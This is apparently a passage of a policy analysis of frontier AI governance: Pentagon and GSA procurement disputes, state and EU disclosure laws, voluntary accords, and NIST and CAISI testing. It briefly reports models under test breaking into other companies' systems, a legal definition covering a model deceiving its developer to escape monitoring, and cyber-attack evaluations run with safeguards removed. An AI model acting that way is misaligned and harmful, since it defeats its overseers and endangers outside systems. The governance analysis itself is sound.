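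Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for suppliers through which a foreign adversary could spy on the government or sabotage it. GSA removed Anthropic from its catalog. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

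Pentagon officials held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a use in the middle of an operation. The law already restricted surveillance, and a company that distrusts the government's reading of it can go to court or decline the business. Anthropic replied that its models weren't reliable enough to choose human targets, and that AI can assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of a person's life, which lawmakers hadn't foreseen. A company knows its model's weaknesses better than a buyer does, which favors Anthropic on reliability, but it has no such advantage in deciding how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

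Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. In August the court ruled that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The other law sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, so the Pentagon could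 keep excluding Anthropic under one law despite having lost under the other.

The dispute is strong evidence that a rich developer will give up federal money over a condition it rejects. The agreement's ceiling was about 1.6% of Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025. But the designation was a much larger threat than a lost contract, since it can also lead companies that work for the Pentagon to drop Claude, and those companies have many other customers. In the invented example, this would raise the $80 million at stake to several hundred million. Anthropic still didn't give in, which suggests that it placed a high value on its limits or its reputation with staff and customers, or that it thought its chances in court were good.

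The appeals court's reasoning may matter beyond this company, though it is unclear how far other courts will extend it. A developer needs some continuing influence over a model to watch for misuse, repair the model after release or withdraw a dangerous version. If officials treat that influence as a security risk, a developer that keeps careful control could look worse to a military buyer than one that hands over its model without asking how it will be used. The Pentagon's concern is legitimate, because no commander wants a supplier to change a system during a battle. A contract could address that concern more narrowly by fixing the version in use and requiring the government's consent to updates.

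Within days of the break with Anthropic, GSA proposed to write the Pentagon's demand into its standard terms. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". A system could not have refused a task because of its vendor's "discretionary policies", although the developer would not have had to retrain the model. The same draft contained the seven-day notice of weaker safeguards, even though it would have freed agencies from many of the developers' limits.

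Industry objected, and in June GSA dropped the broad license (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The June version kept the "no refusals" requirement (Mondaq, *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation*, 2026). Mondaq reports that the final clause still overrides a contractor's commercial agreements wherever the two conflict. A developer that relies on its terms of service to forbid a dangerous use may therefore find that the ban doesn't bind its federal customers. Safeguards built into the model are harder to override by contract.

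### Grok, and what agencies learn from their purchases

The government was less demanding with xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. About a week later, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI that had the same $200 million ceiling as the others. In September, GSA began offering Grok to civilian agencies at 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

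Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that September to ask how xAI had won the award and what the Pentagon would do about Grok's false and offensive answers. Public Citizen and other advocacy groups had already asked OMB to keep Grok out of the government, partly because it seemed to fail the administration's neutrality test. In January 2026, while regulators in several countries were investigating Grok for making sexualized images of real people, Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. Warren then pressed him about giving it access to classified systems.

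A senator's letter can bring out information and embarrass an official, but it can't end a contract. OMB's truthfulness rule was a more direct tool, at least for civilian agencies, yet no agency is known to have dropped Grok under it. That is weak evidence that Grok passed the agencies' acceptance tests, because agencies don't usually publish them. The Pentagon's agreement was harder to influence through purchasing rules. OMB only encourages agencies to apply its rule to national security systems, and the Pentagon used a flexible type of agreement that is generally exempt from the federal purchasing regulations. GAO has warned that such agreements can reduce accountability and transparency.

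Even a determined buyer has to know what to ask for, and federal agencies have been slow to learn from one another. GAO examined 13 AI purchases, covering 44 contracts and agreements, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, and officials told the auditors that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. GAO chose the 13 purchases to show variety, so they don't represent the whole government, but none of the four agencies had policies that required collecting lessons.

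The lost lessons were often about safety in the ordinary sense. Veterans Affairs tried a system that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in survey answers, and retired it in January 2023 because the improvement didn't justify the cost. Staff didn't record any lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on preventing suicide. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), staff found that a model for assessing storm damage from aerial images mixed up different types of home. They told the vendor but didn't record the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract in another region.

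Contract terms and delays also caused problems. FEMA used an existing contract for a tool that helped towns plan for disasters because a new one would have taken too long. The existing terms didn't let the agency require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the purchase. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. With that delay, a safety clause written for one model could easily end up applying to a model two generations newer.

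The managers of Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find possible targets in images, learned that they couldn't hold vendors to account without written performance requirements, so they added such requirements to later contracts. They also gave small contracts to several vendors and tested the results before committing to larger ones, which gave them about as credible a threat to leave a vendor as a buyer can have. GSA runs the same set of tests on several companies' models over time to see whether a new version is worth its price. It could add safety tests without a new law.

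All five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Commerce Department, said they lacked enough technical experts. Without them, an agency notified that a model's safeguards have weakened may have no one who can judge how much it matters. GAO recommended that the four buying agencies require staff to collect lessons and contract language and share them through a GSA-run repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security aimed to update its guidance by July 2026. OMB limited the repository to the executive branch, so a hospital or state government that wants to copy a good safety clause will have to get it another way.

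## Disclosure rules and public commitments

Disclosure informs buyers whom no federal contract covers, such as a state hospital that can't use the federal repository. It also costs the public very little. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws around it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends that choice on the ground that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But disclosure changes a company's conduct only if somebody can use what the company publishes.

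### From a published report to a changed company

Disclosure is supposed to work in four steps. A company publishes something, someone reads and understands it, that reader rewards or punishes the company, and the company behaves better as a result. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil described a similar cycle in *Full Disclosure* (2007).

All four steps happen easily with a hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Passersby see a C and go elsewhere, and the owner notices the lost business and cleans the kitchen.

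Suppose a developer publishes a 200-page report on a new model, and page 140 records that the model gave usable help with a dangerous chemistry task in 3 of 500 attempts. Most customers will never open the report. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand looked at the license agreement. A chemist who reaches page 140 can't tell whether three is a lot, because rival developers ran different tests. If she decides that it is, she may have no way to act on it, since she isn't a customer and customers mostly want help with spreadsheets. The developer can make the model safer or, for less money, leave that test out of the next report.

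### The federal reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023, required companies to report very large training runs to the Commerce Department. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. At full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take almost four months to reach 10^26. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

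Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter and expected no more than 15 companies to have to file them. Anyone who willfully refused to answer risked a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

Only officials would have read the reports, so the rule would not have relied on customers reading them, but its effect would have depended on what the officials did. This was never tested, because President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. In June 2026 he revived part of the idea as voluntary early access to new models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington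 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials have kept the terms private.

The federal rule that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations is no longer in force. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company frameworks from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that most state bills on frontier AI still use that figure as their reference point.

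### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill stricter than SB 53 in 2024, then commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while government checks their claims. SB 53 enacts the trust part of this approach fairly completely and the verification part less completely.

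The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide that a model is too dangerous, when they bring in outside assessors, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish only basic information, such as the model's intended uses.

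The state's Office of Emergency Services receives more information than the public does. Large developers send it a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

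The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either kills or injures someone, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Gemini's break-ins probably didn't qualify, so Google could disclose them four months later without breaking this law.

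Lawmakers deliberately narrowed the definition. An analysis for the California Assembly lists late changes that limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CSIS found that lawmakers added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

Amendments also narrowed the protection for employees who report problems. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes this change. The new protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer elsewhere in the company who reports a violation. But an engineer who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule is in a weaker position, which is when a warning would be most useful.

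Two other provisions limit timely disclosure. A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so outsiders could learn that it had relaxed a safeguard only after the model was on sale. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, which could matter if agencies write terms that override developers' own limits.

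Outsiders also can't easily tell which companies SB 53 covers. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models, all from xAI and OpenAI, exceeded 10^26 operations as of May 2026. That is almost certainly an undercount, because developers rarely publish how much computing they used.

A developer that expects to earn $50 million by releasing a model two weeks early would do so even if it were certain to be fined $1 million, so SB 53 has to work through embarrassment, internal discipline and the evidence it creates, if it works at all. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend it mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Brookings' *What is California's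 AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as groundwork for future policy.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, complaining that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws use the same thresholds and definition of catastrophe, and both require the same kind of published framework.

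New York's rules differ from California's mostly in ways that help verification. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already polices banks' cybersecurity, will receive the reports, and large developers will pay its running costs. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the office can write its own rules, a power that California's emergency office lacks.

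Large developers must also file a statement naming their offices, contacts and, in some cases, major owners, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will then be able to see which companies accept that the law covers them, which California leaves unclear.

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Only the attorney general can bring such a case. Legislators dropped an early version's protection for whistleblowers, a decision CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

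They also dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* (2026), introduced in May 2026, would have outside verifiers check compliance, but it went to committee. Illinois kept the requirement in its law, SB 315, so it is the best place to look for evidence on whether outside checks make developers more honest in their frameworks.

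### Europe's code of practice

The European Union sets legal requirements and uses a voluntary code to explain them. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to meet disclosure rules since August 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also test the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect against theft. The European AI Office can extend these additional requirements to a smaller model if it considers the model dangerous enough.

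The Act describes these duties in a few broad sentences. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

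Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each high-risk model. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the European system relies much more on review by officials than by the public. The code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified experts. The second exception could apply often, because there are so few such experts.

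Deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. CSIS lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for lesser harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A break-in like Gemini's might therefore have required a report within five days.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission gained this power only on August 2, 2026, and has yet to show how willing it is to use it.

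| Rule | Who must comply | What they disclose, and to whom | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, 2023 | Companies training models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data); owners of very large clusters | Training plans, security and test results, to the Commerce Department | $10,000 or a year in prison | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Frameworks and model reports to the public; incidents and internal risks to the state | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
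| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | For the safety duties, developers above 10^25 operations or chosen by the AI Office | Frameworks, model reports and incidents, mostly to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

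### The 2023 White House commitments

Companies made safety promises to the White House before any of these laws existed. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple joined in 2024.

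The companies promised to have both employees and outsiders test their models before release, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they agreed to study risks to society and to use AI on large public problems. The commitments were not binding and included no way to check whether the companies kept them.

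In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies met them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was barely above half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

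A zero means the team found no public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well without describing how could still score zero. Some of the 16 companies build business software on other firms' models, so a promise about frontier weights hardly applies to them. The study is good evidence of what outsiders could confirm two years later, and they could confirm almost nothing about weight security, the promise that matters most to national security.

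Companies did no better at keeping the promises they made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where twenty of them agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. CSIS reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B- for keeping that promise and other leading developers a C or worse. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and published a short one some weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise, but the company suffered no other visible consequence.

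### The White House accord of 2026

The Trump administration's version is the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, signed on September 29, 2026. It followed a series of incidents in which models being tested got into other companies' systems. Anthropic alone had reported four, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Trump signed it with the heads of five companies, Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon came to the meeting but didn't sign, the Hindustan Times reported, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments. The text runs to a single page and describes four layers of control:

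1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking or getting into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
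4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord sets no penalty, and none of its four layers requires anyone to publish what an auditor finds, so the reports go to the company's own board. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the text as promising "confidence that the technology is operating as intended" to each company, its customers and the public, but the public would have to take that on trust.

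Reactions to the accord depended on what people thought should follow it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. The signatories left room for their promises to become law later. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, going by the 120-day deadline in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

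The accord became more concrete after a December 3 meeting, when the White House said that the companies would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

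Dates help, because anyone can check on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor. But their order is odd, because a board may review compliance before the company has finished its standards. An auditor hired at the end of December will have had a month to look.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company can face legal action over a promise that misleads customers, even if the promise itself sets no penalty for breaking it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Since 1983, it has looked for a statement or omission that is likely to mislead, would mislead a reasonable customer, and matters to the customer's choice.

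The commission has often applied this to promises about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook accepted an order to stop and paid nothing. In 2019 the company paid $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before, after the commission found that it had broken that order.

The FTC has also brought cases over untested AI. DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", paid $193,000 in a settlement after the commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed like a lawyer. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that advertised safety tests it hadn't run.

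The FTC would have a strong case against a signatory of the accord that said an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, because the statement would be specific and false. The case would be weak if the audit had happened and the company's next model still broke into a bank's computers, since a promise to monitor a model isn't a promise that nothing will go wrong. The FTC would also have to show that the statement mattered to customers, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may never have heard of the accord. The signatories made that a little easier to show by writing that the controls would give their customers confidence.

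The remedy is slow because a first violation usually brings a twenty-year order, and fines of up to about $53,000 per violation (the 2025 figure) generally come only after a company breaks it. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2021 that the commission can't use its main court procedure to make companies give money back. An order can, however, require regular outside assessments, as Facebook's did. For a frontier developer, twenty years of compulsory audits might benefit the public more than a fine.

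Enforcement also depends on the FTC's willingness to act. In December 2025 the agency set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, citing the administration's AI Action Plan. It is not known to have brought a case against a frontier developer over a safety promise.

Investors may be better placed than customers to sue over false safety claims. When a company sells shares to the public, buyers can sue over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A developer that overstated its safety testing there could owe them substantial damages. The same rule encourages companies to list every danger. Basu noted that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning that gives the company some protection from shareholder lawsuits but does not protect anyone else.

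### Evidence that disclosure changes conduct

The most famous case is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories had to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released, and the government published the figures for each plant. The program set no new limits on pollution, but reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade.

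Disclosure worked partly because investors read the figures and could punish companies by selling their shares. James Hamilton found that companies in the first public release, in June 1989, lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices had reacted worst later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

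How much pollution fell is less certain. Other environmental rules tightened in the same years. Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the air had improved less than the reports implied. Self-reported figures can improve faster than the thing they measure, and AI developers' safety reports are also self-reported.

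Restaurant grades seemed to offer cleaner evidence. Los Angeles County began posting A, B and C cards in January 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hygiene scores rose, restaurants with an A earned about 5.7% more, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years, their study was the standard evidence that simple disclosure can make people safer.

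In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the effect of restaurant grades on illness with better hospital data. They found the same apparent improvement in neighboring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Customers may still have rewarded cleaner restaurants, but little evidence remains that the grades reduced illness. Similarly, a year without an AI disaster would be weak evidence that SB 53 had worked.

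For AI developers, the closest measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team first published in October 2023. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics including training data, computing, risks and use. The average score was 37 for ten developers in the first edition and 58 for fourteen developers seven months later. For the second edition, the researchers asked the companies to fill in reports themselves, and each company disclosed on average about 17 items that it had never made public before.

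The gain didn't last, and in the December 2025 edition thirteen companies averaged about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. The researchers had revised their questions, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but the revisions alone probably don't explain falls that large. Companies that had disclosed voluntarily could stop when secrecy became more valuable, which is a fair argument for making disclosure compulsory.

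The scores measure disclosure rather than safety. IBM came first without competing at the frontier, and many of the questions concern copyright, labor or energy. No study has yet measured whether developers that disclose more also test more carefully or delay more releases.

### The objection that disclosure produces paperwork

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that required disclosure mostly fails, because people don't read the documents, can't understand them, or can't act on them. Lawmakers like it anyway, since it costs the government little and offends few people. Disclosure rules for frontier AI fit this pattern well. Leading developers were already following most of the rules that survived in California and New York, and a company can meet them with a long document written by its lawyers.

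The incentives may even make the documents worse. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a developer takes on more legal risk by promising to stop at a precise test score than by promising "appropriate measures", and a careful lawyer will advise the vaguer promise.

Disclosure documents matter mainly because a few people with power can use them, even if ordinary customers never read them. If a clinic lost patient records because of a flawed coding assistant, a dated risk summary that mentioned the flaw would be strong evidence in court that the developer knew about it. Companies that redact a published document must keep the full version for five years, so a judge can order them to produce it. Inside the company, a safety researcher who wants to hold back a model can cite a public rule that her managers signed, which is stronger than asking them to be careful.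 Federal purchasing officers already have to request model cards.

A dispute in early 2026 showed both the use and the limit of disclosure rules. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require for a model that good at hacking. The group could make that argument only because OpenAI had published the framework. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. No penalty is publicly known.

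Much of what the public learned in 2026 came from reporters and employees, who found out what the required documents left out. Google made its disclosure about Gemini after a newspaper asked questions, and Basu wrote that the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings. This somewhat weakens the case for the documents, although a published promise also gives reporters something to compare the facts with.

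Vagueness is the easier problem to fix. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in a framework among the choices California still has to make. New York may fix the problem first, because its new office can write rules without returning to the legislature. The office could require every large developer to report the same few test results in the same form.

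## Technical standards and government testing

New York's new office can require every developer to submit results from the same tests only after someone has worked out which tests are worth running and how to run them so that different laboratories get the same results. In the United States, that work falls mainly to NIST, which can't give companies orders, so its influence depends on those with more power adopting what it writes.

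### How a voluntary standard gains force

In February 1904, fire destroyed much of downtown Baltimore. Crews came from other cities to help, but many couldn't attach their hoses because the couplings didn't fit Baltimore's hydrants. The government's standards bureau, which later became NIST, collected more than 600 variations of hose coupling from around the country, and a fire-protection association adopted a national size the following year. A century later, only 18 of the 48 largest American cities had hydrants that met the standard.

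Research and a published standard weren't enough to standardize fire hydrants, because nobody required cities to use the standard and each city had to pay for its own new hydrants. Standards are more likely to be adopted when someone with money or authority insists on them. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores it.

Courts can also give force to a standard. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time. A published standard makes such a case easier to win, since the injured person can point to a precaution that experts had already written down.

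NIST's cybersecurity framework followed this route. NIST published it as voluntary advice in 2014, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017. The next year, Ohio gave businesses that follow it or similar standards a defense in some lawsuits over stolen data.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for it. The framework divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and, under these, lists 72 outcomes for organizations to aim for. A hospital that wants an AI assistant to summarize patients' records would name the people responsible for it (govern) and work out who could be hurt if a summary left out an allergy (map). It would then test how often that happens (measure) and decide whether to fix the assistant, limit it or drop it (manage).

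NIST deliberately lets each organization using its framework decide how much risk is acceptable. This makes the framework usable by both a hospital and a bank, but it also means there is no pass-or-fail test, so a frontier developer could follow every step and still release a model that most outsiders would consider too dangerous.

NIST has since written profiles that apply the framework to particular technologies or uses. The best known, from July 2024, covers generative AI. It describes 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile on cybersecurity and AI in December 2025. The guidance closest to frontier developers' work is a separate document on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which reached its second draft in January 2025.

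The White House told NIST in the AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Those subjects have little to do with whether a model can help an attacker, but a company signing a five-year contract may hesitate to rely on a document that each administration can change.

Some states have given the framework legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially follows the generative AI profile or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 law offered a comparable defense before the state replaced it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, so if NIST issued a new standard on frontier testing, they would have to say what they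 had done about it.

Insurers have so far been more inclined to avoid AI risks than to reward good management of them. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

San José's city government and the software company Workday have described how they used NIST's framework to organize their own AI policies. These accounts show that organizations use the framework, but not that their systems became safer. No known published study has compared organizations that adopted the framework with similar ones that didn't, which could show whether adoption changed practice or only added paperwork.

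The nearest evidence comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental impact, which also prescribes a process without setting limits on pollution. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that certified American plants cut their emissions more than other plants did. But ISO 14001 requires outside auditors to certify a plant, and NIST offers no certificate for its AI framework. Auditors can certify companies under the international counterpart, ISO 42001, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. A certificate shows that a company has a working management process, which is useful to a corporate customer but is little evidence of how dangerous the company's next model is.

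### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

CAISI, NIST's testing center, inherited agreements that its predecessor signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the AI Action Plan, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

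CAISI can test models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators want to know what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, including on classified networks.

The agreements are voluntary and support what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". NIST mentions no power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the original agreements also had no provision for telling the public about test results. In late 2024 the government published joint American and British evaluations of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, but few of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations are public.

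CAISI has been more open about Chinese models, whose developers have no such agreements with it. CAISI needs no permission to test these models because anyone can download their weights. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's 2026 evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI's private tests placed it closer to the older GPT-5. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

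CAISI concluded that the gap between American and Chinese AI was widening. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding steady, and that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, were only four to seven months behind. These estimates rest on different tests, so they could all be right. But CAISI's parent department wants American companies to win, so CAISI is poorly placed to settle the question alone.

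CAISI and UK AISI's assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is more informative about safety. The agencies published it in July 2026 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). They measured how far models got in attacking 41 known flaws in Chrome's code and in a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores.

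| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress on the 41 browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws on which a model gained full control | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step break-in | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result probably overstates what the model could do against a well-run company. The American models scored much higher, but the institutes had switched off those models' safeguards for the test. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. A bank's security staff can use that finding because attackers can download the same model, but they have no equivalent public report on how well each American model's safeguards work.

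### Fixes that followed government tests

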